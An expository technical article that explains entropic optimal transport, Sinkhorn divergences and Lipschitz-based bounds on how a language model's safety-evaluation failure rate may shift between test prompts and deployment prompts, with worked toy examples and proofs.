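# Entropic optimal transport and the shift in a safety evaluation's error after deployment

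## What is an entropic transport distance between test prompts and deployment prompts?

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model fails on a chosen set of prompts, for example by giving working instructions for a weapon. After release, users send their own prompts, and the model may fail more or less often than it did in the test.

Optimal transport measures the distance between two collections of points as the least average movement needed to turn one into the other. Groppe and Hundrieser (2024), in *Lower Complexity Adaptation for Empirical Entropic Optimal Transport*, trace it from Monge, who studied how best to move soil in 1781, to Kantorovich, who opened the way to its use in economics. Entropic optimal transport is a modified version that computers can calculate for larger collections. Applied to prompts, it gives a single number for how far the test prompts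 are from the deployment prompts. If that number could set an upper limit on the change in the failure rate, a developer would learn something about failures in deployment from the prompts, before anyone had scored a deployment response.

### Which error?

The test prompts are treated as random draws from an evaluation distribution P, and the deployment distribution Q describes the prompts the model receives in use. For a prompt x, g(x) is the probability that a judge marks the model's response as a failure. It is a probability because the model can answer the same prompt well on one try and badly on the next. The failure rate R_P is the average of g(x) over prompts from P, and R_Q is the average over prompts from Q.

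The "evaluation's error" to bound here is the gap R_Q − R_P, the model's failure rate in use minus its failure rate on the test. The phrase could also mean R_P itself, or the mistakes of the judge, which is often another language model.

Judge mistakes still leak into the gap, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the arithmetic. They work with the share of correct answers, but the algebra is the same for failures. Suppose the judge catches a true failure with probability q₁ and passes an acceptable response with probability q₀. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge reports on average

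(q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.95, a true failure rate of 2% is reported as 6.7%, and most of the reported failures are false alarms. Real judges can also overcount failures. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, people checked 500 verdicts. The judge had marked 43 safe responses as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones, so it counted 226 unsafe responses where people counted 186. Such mistakes can also change a ranking. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest after a correction for false positives.

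Judge errors distort the gap less. If the judge is equally accurate on both sets of prompts, subtracting one reported rate from the other removes the constant 1 − q₀, and the reported gap is q₀ + q₁ − 1 times the true one. With the *SARSteer* figures, that factor is about 0.85. A judge that is less accurate on deployment prompts than on test prompts is a bigger problem, because it can create a gap where none exists. From here on, a failure is whatever the judge marks as one.

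The gap can arise from covariate shift, in which the prompts change but the function g from prompt to outcome stays fixed. It can also arise from concept shift, in which g changes, for instance because the developer updates the model.

### From prompts to points

Optimal transport needs a distance between any two prompts, which is usually computed with a text embedding model. The model converts a piece of text into a fixed-length list of numbers (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). This list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and training places texts of similar meaning close together. Practitioners commonly compare two points by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they lie in the same direction from the origin. If every point is first scaled to length 1, the straight-line distance between two points is the square root of 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity). A cosine similarity of 0.98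 then corresponds to a distance of 0.20, and 0.96 to 0.28.

What counts as similar depends on what the embedding model learned in training, so two sets of prompts can be close under one embedding and far apart under another. Embedding models also differ in how much text they can encode before they cut it off. A long prompt whose harmful request comes after the cut-off has the same embedding as a harmless prompt that is identical up to that point.

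Negation is the best-known weakness of embedding similarity. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the pair "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", whose embeddings have high cosine similarity although the sentences contradict each other. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a starker example, using a long sentence about funding for a grants programme. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the negation counted as the smaller change.

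Part of this, though, comes from how people write reversals. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of agent systems that rely on similarity thresholds, found that reversing a statement appeared to move its embedding less than faithfully restating it in all 180 comparisons. But the reversals kept most of the original words, while the restatements kept almost none. With word overlap controlled, reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embedding distances therefore reflect both negation and wording, and in ordinary text the effect of wording can be much larger. This is a problem for a safety test because a request for help preventing a poisoning can differ by only a few words from a request for help committing one.

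### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

Once prompts are represented as points, P and Q are distributions over a space with a distance d(x, y). The support of a distribution is roughly the region where its probability lies. More precisely, a point belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). Deployment prompts may well fall outside the support of the test distribution, which is called support mismatch.

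A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution that pairs test prompts with deployment prompts and has P and Q as its marginals. For finite sets of prompts, it is a table with a row for each test prompt, a column for each deployment prompt, and the probability of each pair in the corresponding cell. Each row must add up to the weight of its test prompt, and each column to the weight of its deployment prompt. A coupling may split one test prompt's weight among several deployment prompts, which makes it possible to compare lists of different lengths. The independent coupling, which always exists, multiplies the row weight by the column weight in every cell and so pairs prompts at random.

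The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance between paired prompts over all couplings:

W_1(P,Q) = minimum over couplings π of the sum of π(x,y) × d(x,y).

It is a distance in the mathematical sense. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves that it is symmetric, is zero only when P equals Q, and satisfies the triangle inequality. It also has the strengths and flaws of the underlying distance d.

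A toy case small enough for hand calculation has prompts on a line. Let P put half its probability at 0 and half at 1, and let Q put half at 0.2 and half at 1.2. One can think of two topics, each of which users phrase a little differently from the people who wrote the test. Let s be the probability that a coupling sends from 0 to 0.2. The row and column totals, all equal to 0.5, then fix the rest of the table:

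| | to 0.2 | to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 | s (distance 0.2) | 0.5 − s (distance 1.2) |
| from 1 | 0.5 − s (distance 0.8) | s (distance 0.2) |

The average distance is 0.2s + 1.2(0.5 − s) + 0.8(0.5 − s) + 0.2s, which simplifies to 1 − 1.6s. It is smallest at s = 0.5, the largest value the table permits, where every point moves to its near neighbour, so W_1 = 1 − 0.8 = 0.20. The independent coupling has s = 0.25 and an average distance of 0.60.

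The supports of P and Q share no points here, yet the distance is small. Measures that compare probabilities point by point do not reflect this closeness. Total variation, for example, is at its maximum whenever two supports are disjoint, so it would be the same if Q lay 200 units away instead of 0.2. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, give this insensitivity to distance as a reason for preferring transport.

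### The entropic plan

Computing W_1 exactly gets expensive. According to Groppe and Hundrieser, the work for standard exact methods grows in the worst case with the cube of the number of points, which in effect limits them to about 10,000. Entropic transport lowers the cost by rewarding couplings for being spread out, and the yardstick for spread is relative entropy. For a coupling π it is

KL(π) = sum of π(x,y) × log[π(x,y) / (P(x)Q(y))],

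with natural logarithms. It is zero for the independent coupling and positive for every other. It therefore measures how strongly the pairing ties a test prompt to particular deployment prompts.

The entropic plan is the coupling that minimises the average distance plus ε times the relative entropy, where ε > 0 is the regularisation strength. Several couplings can tie for the minimum in W_1, but the entropic plan is always unique. It also spreads probability more widely. With 1,000 equally weighted prompts on each side, some optimal coupling for W_1 uses at most 1,999 of the million prompt pairs, by a result in Peyré's book, while the entropic plan puts some probability on every pair.

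Since relative entropy is a pure number, ε has the same units as the distance. An ε of 0.5 is therefore mild if typical prompts are 50 apart and heavy if they are 0.5 apart. Embeddings of length 1 are never more than 2 apart.

In the toy case, take ε = 0.5. The table for s has two cells of s and two of 0.5 − s, each compared with 0.25, so the total to minimise is

1 − 1.6s + 0.5 × [2s log(4s) + (1 − 2s) log(2 − 4s)].

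Pairing every point with its near neighbour (s = 0.5) gives 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.55, and pairing at random gives 0.60 + 0 = 0.60. The minimum lies between the two. The derivative is zero when log[s / (0.5 − s)] = 1.6, so s / (0.5 − s) = 4.95 and s = 0.416. The entropic plan sends a mass of 0.416 from each point to its near neighbour and the remaining 0.084 to the far one.

### Sinkhorn's algorithm

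Calculus is enough to solve a table with one free number, but for a table with a million cells, one uses Sinkhorn's algorithm. Every cell of the entropic plan equals exp(−distance/ε) times one factor for its row and one factor for its column. Only those factors are unknown, and the algorithm finds them by correcting the rows and the columns in turn. This kind of matrix scaling has a long history in statistics and economics, and Peyré credits Marco Cuturi's work with turning it into a large-scale tool for transport in machine learning.

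In the toy case the starting table of exp(−distance/0.5) is

| | to 0.2 | to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 | 0.670 | 0.091 |
| from 1 | 0.202 | 0.670 |

The first step multiplies each row by the number that makes it add up to 0.5. The rows become (0.440, 0.060) and (0.116, 0.384), but the columns add up to 0.556 and 0.444. The second step multiplies each column by the number that makes it add up to 0.5, which changes the rows to (0.396, 0.067) and (0.104, 0.433). The rows now miss their totals by 0.037. After another round of both steps, they miss by 0.016. With more rounds, the table settles at (0.416, 0.084) and (0.084, 0.416), the same plan as before.

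Each step of a round processes every cell once, so at a fixed precision the work grows roughly with the square of the number of prompts instead of the cube. When ε is small, the starting table has very uneven entries and the algorithm takes more rounds. Real prompt sets are also samples from P and Q, which adds a sampling error that more rounds cannot remove.

### Three numbers from one plan

Papers and software use the name "Sinkhorn" for several outputs of this calculation that can differ a good deal, and three of them matter here.

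The plan cost is the average distance under the entropic plan, without the entropy term. In the toy case it is 1 − 1.6 × 0.416 = 0.33. It exceeds W_1 because the plan moves some probability farther than necessary.

The entropic cost, OT_ε, is the plan cost plus ε times the relative entropy of the plan. The relative entropy is 0.832 × log(1.664) + 0.168 × log(0.336) = 0.24. With ε = 0.5, OT_ε = 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.45.

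Some authors subtract ordinary entropy instead of adding relative entropy. Both versions give the same plan, but their values differ by ε times the sum of the entropies of P and Q, which is 0.5 × 1.39 = 0.69 here. A program that subtracts entropy would return a negative distance, about −0.24, for the toy case. Anyone who compares published figures has to check which version they come from.

The plan cost and OT_ε are both positive even when the prompt distribution has not changed. If users send prompts from the test distribution, then Q = P. The distances in the table are then 0 for staying put and 1 for crossing over, so the average distance is 1 − 2s. The same derivative condition becomes log[s / (0.5 − s)] = 2, which gives s = 0.440. The plan cost is 0.12, the relative entropy is 0.33, and the entropic cost of P with itself is 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.28. A developer who looked only at OT_ε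 would mistake this 0.28 for a shift.

The Sinkhorn divergence removes this offset:

S_ε(P,Q) = OT_ε(P,Q) − ½ OT_ε(P,P) − ½ OT_ε(Q,Q).

In the toy case, Q is P moved 0.2 to the right, so its self-cost is also 0.28, and S_ε = 0.45 − 0.14 − 0.14 = 0.17. Feydy and colleagues proved that for distributions with bounded support in ordinary Euclidean space, with straight-line distance as the cost, S_ε is never negative and is zero only when P equals Q. S_ε is the same under either entropy convention, as long as all three terms use the same one, because the extra terms cancel.

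### What ε does

As ε goes to 0, the entropy term loses its weight and all three numbers tend to W_1. As ε grows, the plan tends to the independent coupling. The plan cost and OT_ε then both tend to the average distance between a random test prompt and a random deployment prompt. For S_ε, Feydy and colleagues give the limit, which with distance as the cost is

E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′| − ½ E|Y − Y′|,

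where E means the average, |·| is the distance, X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. This is half of what statisticians call the squared energy distance, a standard quantity for testing whether two samples come from the same population. Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences*, accordingly treat ε as a dial between transport and this kind of comparison. In the toy case the limit is 0.60 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.10, half of W_1.

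Repeating the hand calculation at other settings gives the whole range:

| ε | Plan cost | OT_ε | Self-cost of P, and of Q | S_ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| limit at 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| limit as ε grows | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

All three quantities equal W_1 at ε = 0. As ε grows, the plan cost and OT_ε rise while S_ε falls, and this ordering determines which of them can replace W_1 in a bound on the failure rate. At ε = 0.1, the plan cost and S_ε both agree with W_1 to two decimals, but OT_ε is a third higher. Almost all of that excess is the entropy term, which penalizes the plan for pairing each prompt with its neighbour instead of at random.

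## How does a transport distance bound a change in failure rate?

A distance between two sets of prompts tells a developer nothing about failures unless failures depend on distance in some known way. The usual assumption is that g, the function that gives each prompt's probability of failure, has a Lipschitz constant L. For any two prompts x and y,

|g(y) − g(x)| ≤ L × d(x, y).

L is the largest change in failure probability per unit of distance. With L = 0.5, two prompts that are 0.2 apart can differ in failure probability by at most 0.1. To keep the argument simple, we assume for now that g stays the same after deployment and that the developer knows L. Either assumption can fail, and even if both hold, a large L makes the bound useless.

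### The bound in three lines

Take any coupling of P and Q, and draw a pair (X, Y) from it, where X is a test prompt and Y a deployment prompt. Then

R_Q − R_P = E[g(Y)] − E[g(X)]

= E[g(Y) − g(X)]

≤ L × E[d(X, Y)].

The first line holds because X on its own follows P and Y on its own follows Q, however the coupling pairs them. The second joins two averages into one, and the third applies the Lipschitz condition to every pair. The result holds for every coupling, so it holds for the one with the smallest average distance. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit for a fall in the failure rate. Therefore

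|R_Q − R_P| ≤ L × W_1(P, Q).

In the toy case, P has prompts at 0 and 1, and Q has them at 0.2 and 1.2. Let the failure probability be 0.1 at 0, 0.3 at 0.2, 0.5 at 1 and 0.7 at 1.2, with straight lines in between. The steepest stretches have slope 1, so L = 1. The failure rate is 0.30 on the test and 0.50 in deployment, and the gap of 0.20 equals L × W_1. The independent coupling gives a bound of 0.60, which is valid but three times the actual gap.

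The bound limits how much the failure rate can change, but not whether it rises or falls. If the failure rate in testing is 2% and L × W_1 is 0.05, the rate in deployment could be anywhere from 0% to 7%.

### What duality adds

The three lines leave open whether a cleverer argument could give a smaller limit. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality settles this. It is the equation

W_1(P, Q) = maximum of E_Q[f] − E_P[f] over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1,

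where E_P and E_Q are averages over P and Q. The three-line argument already shows that the right side cannot exceed the left. The new part is that some function reaches it.

The textbook *Functional Analysis* (2021) proves this for compact spaces, which include the sphere on which embeddings of length 1 lie. The proof starts from pairs of functions φ and ψ with φ(x) + ψ(y) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y. Averaging that inequality over any coupling shows that E_P[φ] + E_Q[ψ] is at most the average distance. An older theorem of Kantorovich shows that the best such pairs come as close to W_1 as one likes. The proof then replaces each pair with the single function

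f(x) = minimum over y of d(x, y) − ψ(y).

By the triangle inequality, f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and it separates the two averages at least as well as the pair did. A compactness argument shows that some function achieves the maximum. If a developer does not scale embeddings to length 1, the formula still holds for distributions with a finite average distance from the origin. According to *A Differential Equation Approach for Wasserstein GANs and Beyond* (2024), a maximising function generally exists in this case too.

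Multiplying the maximising function by L gives a function with Lipschitz constant L whose average changes by exactly L × W_1. Someone who knows only P, Q and L therefore cannot improve on the bound, unless the scaled function needs a wider range than the 0 to 1 allowed for a failure probability.

The exception matters when L is large. Suppose 1% of the traffic moves a distance of 2, and L = 3. Then L × W_1 = 0.06, but moving 1% of the traffic can change the failure rate by at most 0.01. Replacing L × d(x, y) with the smaller of L × d(x, y) and 1 fixes this. The capped quantity is also a distance, so the duality theorem applies to it and gives the exact worst case for a function between 0 and 1, which is 0.01 in this example.

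Individual test results can tighten the bound further. For a deployment prompt y, the Lipschitz condition gives g(y) ≤ g(x) + L × d(x, y) for every test prompt x, so the developer can use whichever x gives the lowest limit. Averaged over Q, these limits never exceed R_P + L × W_1, and they can be far lower. Suppose the test prompts at 0 and 1 have failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, L = 1, and all users send the prompt at 0. The transport bound is 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80, while the prompt-by-prompt limit is 0.10, which is the true rate. The prompt-by-prompt limit requires estimating g(x) for each test prompt, which takes many responses per prompt, while one response per prompt is enough to estimate R_P.

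### Which entropic quantities keep the bound?

Because the argument works for any coupling, it works for the entropic plan. The plan cost cannot be below W_1, the smallest average distance over all couplings, and the entropy term in OT_ε is never negative. Hence

W_1 ≤ plan cost ≤ OT_ε.

Multiplying either entropic quantity by L therefore gives a valid but looser bound on the change in failure rate. In the toy case with ε = 0.5, the three numbers are 0.20, 0.33 and 0.45.

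There is a simple limit on how loose they can get. OT_ε is the smallest value of average distance plus ε times relative entropy, so it cannot exceed that sum for any particular coupling. The independent coupling has zero relative entropy, so OT_ε is at most the average distance between a random test prompt and a random deployment prompt. For n equally weighted prompts on each side, some optimal coupling for W_1 matches them one to one, and its relative entropy is log n. This gives

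OT_ε ≤ W_1 + ε × log n.

With 1,000 prompts, log n is 6.9, so an ε of 0.01 adds at most 0.07. An ε of 0.1 can add up to 0.69, which is large when embeddings are never more than 2 apart.

Chen and Xia include OT_ε in their error bound, next to a separate term for changed outcomes. They note that OT_ε rises with ε and recommend a small non-zero ε. Their algorithm defaults to 0.01, though they used 0.2 in their experiments on real data. They avoid zero because their term for changed outcomes depends on the transport plan, which is guaranteed to be unique only for positive ε. Their proof only needs the average distance under the entropic plan, so they could replace OT_ε with that distance and get a tighter bound from the same calculation.

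The argument needs a true coupling, and Sinkhorn's algorithm doesn't quite produce one if it stops early. In the toy case, the rows miss their totals by 0.037 after one round, and the table's average distance is 0.330, slightly below the true plan's 0.334. Using this smaller distance is unsafe because it could make the bound too low. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) describes a rounding step, due to Altschuler and colleagues, that turns such a table into a valid coupling. It scales down the rows and columns whose totals are too large, then adds the missing probability back where totals fall short. In the toy case, the rounded table has an average distance of 0.355, which is slightly above the true plan's and safe to use in the bound.

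### A bound that never reports zero shift

If deployment prompts follow the test distribution exactly, W_1 is zero, so the bound on the change in failure rate is correctly zero. OT_ε and the plan cost are still positive in this case, unless P consists of a single point.

In the toy case with ε = 0.5 and L = 1, even if the prompts have not changed, a bound based on OT_ε would allow the failure rate to change by 28 percentage points, and one based on the plan cost would allow a change of 12 points.

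This offset can also rank test sets in the wrong order. Feydy and colleagues found that adjusting one distribution to minimise its OT_ε to another produces a shrunken copy of the target. Suppose users divide equally among prompts at 0, 0.5 and 1, and take ε = 1. A safety test that reproduces this mix exactly has an OT_ε of 0.38, while one that repeats only the middle prompt has an OT_ε of 0.33. Both bounds are valid, but a developer who chose the test with the smaller value would choose the one that ignores two thirds of the traffic. W_1 ranks the tests correctly, with 0 for the exact copy and 0.33 for the repeated prompt.

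### Why the Sinkhorn divergence does not keep the bound

The Sinkhorn divergence S_ε subtracts this offset, which both *Debiaser Beware* (2022) and *Sinkhorn-Drifting Generative Models* (2026) describe as debiasing. When the aim is to make one distribution match another, as in training a generative model, the score should reach its minimum at a perfect match. Subtracting the offset does not by itself make S_ε suitable for a bound, because the number used in a bound must never be too small.

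S_ε fails that requirement in the toy case. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the true gap is 0.20 but S_ε is 0.17. OT_ε exceeds W_1 by 0.25 and the subtraction removes 0.28, so S_ε is much closer to W_1 than OT_ε is, but falls below it.

This is no accident of the example. When the cost is the distance itself, S_ε never exceeds W_1. The proof needs two facts from Feydy and colleagues. First, OT_ε is convex in P and in Q separately. Second, its slopes with respect to P and Q are two functions on prompts, here called a and b. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

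OT_ε(P, P) ≥ OT_ε(P, Q) + E_P[b] − E_Q[b]

OT_ε(Q, Q) ≥ OT_ε(P, Q) + E_Q[a] − E_P[a].

Subtracting half of each from OT_ε(P, Q) leaves

S_ε ≤ ½ (E_Q[b] − E_P[b]) + ½ (E_P[a] − E_Q[a]).

Both a and b are smoothed minimums of distances, so their Lipschitz constants are at most 1. By duality, each bracket is then at most W_1, and the full ordering is

S_ε ≤ W_1 ≤ plan cost ≤ OT_ε.

If S_ε is less than W_1, duality also gives a function whose average changes by more than L × S_ε. If L is small enough for that function to stay between 0 and 1, it is a possible failure function, so L × S_ε is not a valid bound on the change in failure rate.

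The shortfall can be far worse when a small share of users sends something new. Let every test prompt sit at 0. In deployment, 99% of prompts are still at 0, but 1% are at distance 1, where the model always fails. With g(x) = x and L = 1, the failure rate rises from 0 to 0.01. There is only one way to couple a single point with Q, so W_1, the plan cost and OT_ε are all 0.01 whatever the value of ε. The self-cost of P is zero, but the self-cost of Q is not, and S_ε subtracts half of it:

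| ε | True gap | OT_ε | S_ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit at 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0072 |
| 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0003 |
| limit as ε grows | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |

At ε = 0.5, the toy case lost about a seventh of the true gap, and this case loses more than nine tenths. The last row is the large-ε limit of S_ε, which is half the squared energy distance. *From Optimal Transport to Discrepancy* (2020) also derives this limit. If a share p of the traffic moves a distance of 1, the limit is p², while W_1 is p. A 1% shift then counts as 0.01%, and a 0.1% shift as 0.0001%. Multiplying L by S_ε would therefore mislead a safety team most about small shifts, which are the ones it most needs to catch because severe failures are often rare.

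The repair is to add the self-costs back:

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ L × [S_ε + ½ OT_ε(P, P) + ½ OT_ε(Q, Q)].

The bracket equals OT_ε(P, Q), so this restores the valid bound, along with its offset at zero shift. In the rare-failure case at ε = 0.1, adding 0.0028 to 0.0072 gives the original 0.01. In the toy case at ε = 0.5, the correction raises 0.17 back to 0.45. Readers can therefore convert a published S_ε into a bound only if the self-costs are published with it.

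S_ε is still useful as a lower limit on W_1, although the bound on the failure rate must use the upper limit, which is the plan cost. In the toy case, the two limits place W_1 between 0.17 and 0.33 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.1 they agree to within about 0.0003, so a developer can see that a smaller ε would hardly tighten the bound.

### Earlier bounds from domain adaptation

Bounding error with a transport distance comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from labelled data in one setting (the source) and are used in another (the target), where labels are scarce or missing. El Hamri, Bennani and Falih (2022), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Domain Adaptation with Hierarchical Optimal Transport*, describe how the field's bounds first used total variation, then measures tailored to a particular class of models, and later the Wasserstein distance.

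Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, proved one of the early Wasserstein bounds. Leaving out the sampling error, it is

target error ≤ source error + W_1 + λ.

The W_1 term comes from the same step as above. They write the difference in errors as an average over a coupling, bound it by the average distance under that coupling, and minimise over couplings. They assume that the loss has norm at most 1 in a particular space of smooth functions, and they measure distance with the matching metric. This implies that the loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in that metric. The argument needs only this Lipschitz bound, so their assumption is stronger than necessary.

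The extra term λ is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single model in the class can achieve. It enters because the W_1 step compares two models with each other, while the target error compares a model with the true labels, which may follow different rules in the two settings. Redko and colleagues connect the two comparisons through the model that achieves this smallest sum, which adds that model's source and target errors to the bound.

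Nobody can compute λ without target labels. El Hamri and colleagues call it non-estimable, and Dhouib and Maghsudi (2022), in *Connecting Sufficient Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, note that finding the best joint model normally requires target labels. λ can also be too large to ignore. Redko and colleagues describe an extreme case in which transport moves the positive source examples onto negative target examples. W_1 is then small, but λ is very large because no model can fit both sets of labels.

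For a safety evaluation with a fixed g, the bound has no λ term. The function g is the failure rate of the model's responses to each prompt, and it is the same before and after deployment, so the proof needs no bridging model. This approach requires assuming that g is fixed and that L is known.

Redko and colleagues also argue that transport gives tighter bounds than total variation, because W_1 is at most the largest possible distance times the total variation. For failure rates, this advantage depends on L. Total variation bounds the gap for any g between 0 and 1, without a smoothness assumption. If embeddings are at most 2 apart, L × W_1 is guaranteed to be at least as tight only when L is 0.5 or less. The capped distance gives a bound no larger than either, so there is no need to choose between them.

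In *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017) transported inputs and labels together, so that matching two inputs with different labels adds a penalty. Since the target labels are missing, they used the model's predictions instead. Their bound includes the source and target errors of a best joint model, so it still requires target labels.

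But Courty and colleagues also relaxed the smoothness assumption in a way that carries over to failure rates. They allow a small share of the paired examples to break the Lipschitz condition. Suppose that, under some coupling, at most a share φ of the pairs differ in failure probability by more than L times their distance. Each of those pairs can change the average by at most 1, so

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ L × (average distance) + φ.

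With L = 0.5, an average distance of 0.1 and φ = 0.02, the limit is 0.07. Including φ means that a few abrupt changes in the model's behaviour no longer force L to be very large. But φ depends on the failure probabilities of deployment prompts, so checking it requires scoring deployment responses. Chen and Xia's term for changed outcomes can also be estimated, unlike λ, but only with labelled examples from both evaluation and deployment.

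## What if the link between prompt and outcome changes too?

The bound L × W_1(P, Q) relies on g staying the same after deployment. Suppose users send exactly the test prompts, but the developer has connected the model to a web browser since the test, and the failure rate rises from 2% to 5%. W_1 is zero, so the bound is also zero, even though the failure rate has risen by 3 percentage points.

To allow for this, let g_P(x) be the probability of failure on prompt x under test conditions, and g_Q(x) the same probability in deployment. The simplest repair adds and subtracts E_Q[g_P], the failure rate the model would have on deployment prompts under test conditions:

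R_Q − R_P = (E_Q[g_P] − E_P[g_P]) + (E_Q[g_Q] − E_Q[g_P]).

In the first bracket only the prompts change, so the earlier argument limits it to L × W_1, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of g_P. In the second only the function changes. Therefore

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ L × W_1(P, Q) + E_Q|g_Q − g_P|.

The last term is concept shift in the ordinary sense, where the same prompt leads to a different outcome. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, object that such a term is undefined when deployment inputs fall where there is no test data. They compare outcomes at paired inputs instead, and their 2026 revision keeps that idea.

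### The Chen–Xia bound

The theorem is about a model h that predicts a label from an input. An example is a content filter that reads a prompt and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the prompt is to be harmful. The label is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. With the test as the source and deployment as the target, the theorem is

deployment error ≤ test error + L_h × L′_ℓ × OT_ε(P, Q) + L_ℓ × C_ε.

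Both errors are averages of a loss ℓ(u, h(x)), which compares the label u with the output h(x). The constants are:

- L_h, the largest change in the filter's output per unit of distance between prompts
- L′_ℓ, the largest change in the loss per unit of change in the output
- L_ℓ, the largest change in the loss per unit of change in the label.

For the absolute loss |u − h(x)|, L_ℓ and L′_ℓ are both 1. Other losses can be much steeper. Chen and Xia give the constants for cross-entropy, a common training loss, when outputs stay between a and 1 − a. With a = 0.01, L_ℓ is 4.6 and L′_ℓ is 100, so the same shift in prompts counts a hundred times as much as under the absolute loss.

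C_ε is the concept shift along the entropic plan π:

C_ε = sum of π(x, y) × W_1(test labels at x, deployment labels at y).

The label for a given prompt can be random, for instance because reviewers disagree about borderline cases. When labels are 0 or 1, W_1 between two label distributions is the absolute difference between their probabilities of a 1. If x is labelled harmful 10% of the time in the test and y is labelled harmful 30% of the time in deployment, the pair (x, y) adds 0.2 times its weight in the plan.

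### The proof

The proof extends the three-line argument for a fixed g from pairs of prompts to pairs of labelled prompts.

It starts from a separate Lipschitz condition, which lets the loss respond at different rates to the label and to the output. Combined with the Lipschitz constant of the filter, it gives, for any two labelled prompts (x, u) and (y, v),

|ℓ(v, h(y)) − ℓ(u, h(x))| ≤ L_ℓ × |v − u| + L_h × L′_ℓ × d(x, y).

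Next, Chen and Xia couple labelled test prompts with labelled deployment prompts in two steps. They first draw a pair of prompts (x, y) from the entropic plan. They then draw the labels (u, v) from the coupling that achieves W_1 between the test label distribution at x and the deployment label distribution at y. In the example with probabilities of 10% and 30%, both labels are 1 with probability 0.1, both are 0 with probability 0.7, and only the deployment label is 1 with probability 0.2.

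This construction has the right marginals. The prompt x follows P, and given x, u follows the test label distribution regardless of which y is paired with x, so (x, u) is distributed like a labelled test example. By the same reasoning, (y, v) is distributed like a labelled deployment example.

The last step is to average the inequality over the glued coupling. The average of the left side is at least the difference between the two errors. On the right, the average of |v − u| is C_ε by construction, and the average of d(x, y) is the plan cost, which is at most OT_ε.

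The plan pairs prompts without regard to their labels, so the glued coupling may not be the best one for labelled examples. A coupling chosen for prompts and labels together, as in the joint transport of Courty and colleagues, could give a smaller total.

### What the concept-shift term measures

We can apply C_ε to a safety evaluation by treating the judge's verdict as the label. The probability of a verdict of 1 is g_P(x) in the test and g_Q(y) in deployment, and C_ε is the average of |g_Q(y) − g_P(x)| over the entropic plan.

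This average can be positive even when neither the prompts nor the outcomes have shifted. Suppose P and Q both put half their probability at 0 and half at 1, and the model never fails at 0 and always fails at 1. With ε = 0.5, the entropic plan moves 12% of the probability to the other prompt, where the outcome is the opposite, so C_ε is 0.12. For a filter that labels both prompts perfectly, with h(x) = x and the absolute loss, the full bound allows an error of 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40, although the true error is zero.

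The amount of this blur depends on how large ε is relative to the distance between prompts with different outcomes. If nothing has changed, and two equally common prompts are a distance D apart, one that always leads to failure and one that never does, then C_ε is 1 / (1 + exp(D/ε)). For a statement and its negation 0.20 apart, C_ε would be 0.27 at the ε of 0.2 that Chen and Xia used on real data, and practically zero at their default of 0.01.

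C_ε also responds to a change in the prompts alone, and making ε small does not fix this problem. The table compares C_ε with ordinary concept shift, E_Q|g_Q − g_P|, in three cases. The first is the case just described. The second is the earlier toy case, in which every prompt moves 0.2 to the right while g stays fixed, so the failure probabilities rise from 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.7. In the third, the prompts stay at 0 and 1 and g rises by the same amounts.

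| What changes | True gap | Ordinary concept shift | C_ε, limit at ε = 0 | C_ε, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Only the prompts | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Only the function g | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

C_ε is almost the same whether the prompts or the function g changed. The distance between prompts still distinguishes the two cases: at small ε, it is 0.20 if the prompts changed and zero if only g did. But when the prompts have moved, we can't tell from C_ε how much of it comes from a change in g.

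Chen and Xia prove that their term reduces to the ordinary one when ε = 0, P = Q and each input has a single fixed label, but when P = Q there is no covariate shift to separate out.

### The need for deployment labels

Estimating C_ε requires labelled deployment prompts, so the bound is circular as a prediction. Anyone with those labels can estimate the deployment error directly by running the filter on the same prompts and averaging the loss, without an embedding, Lipschitz constant or transport plan.

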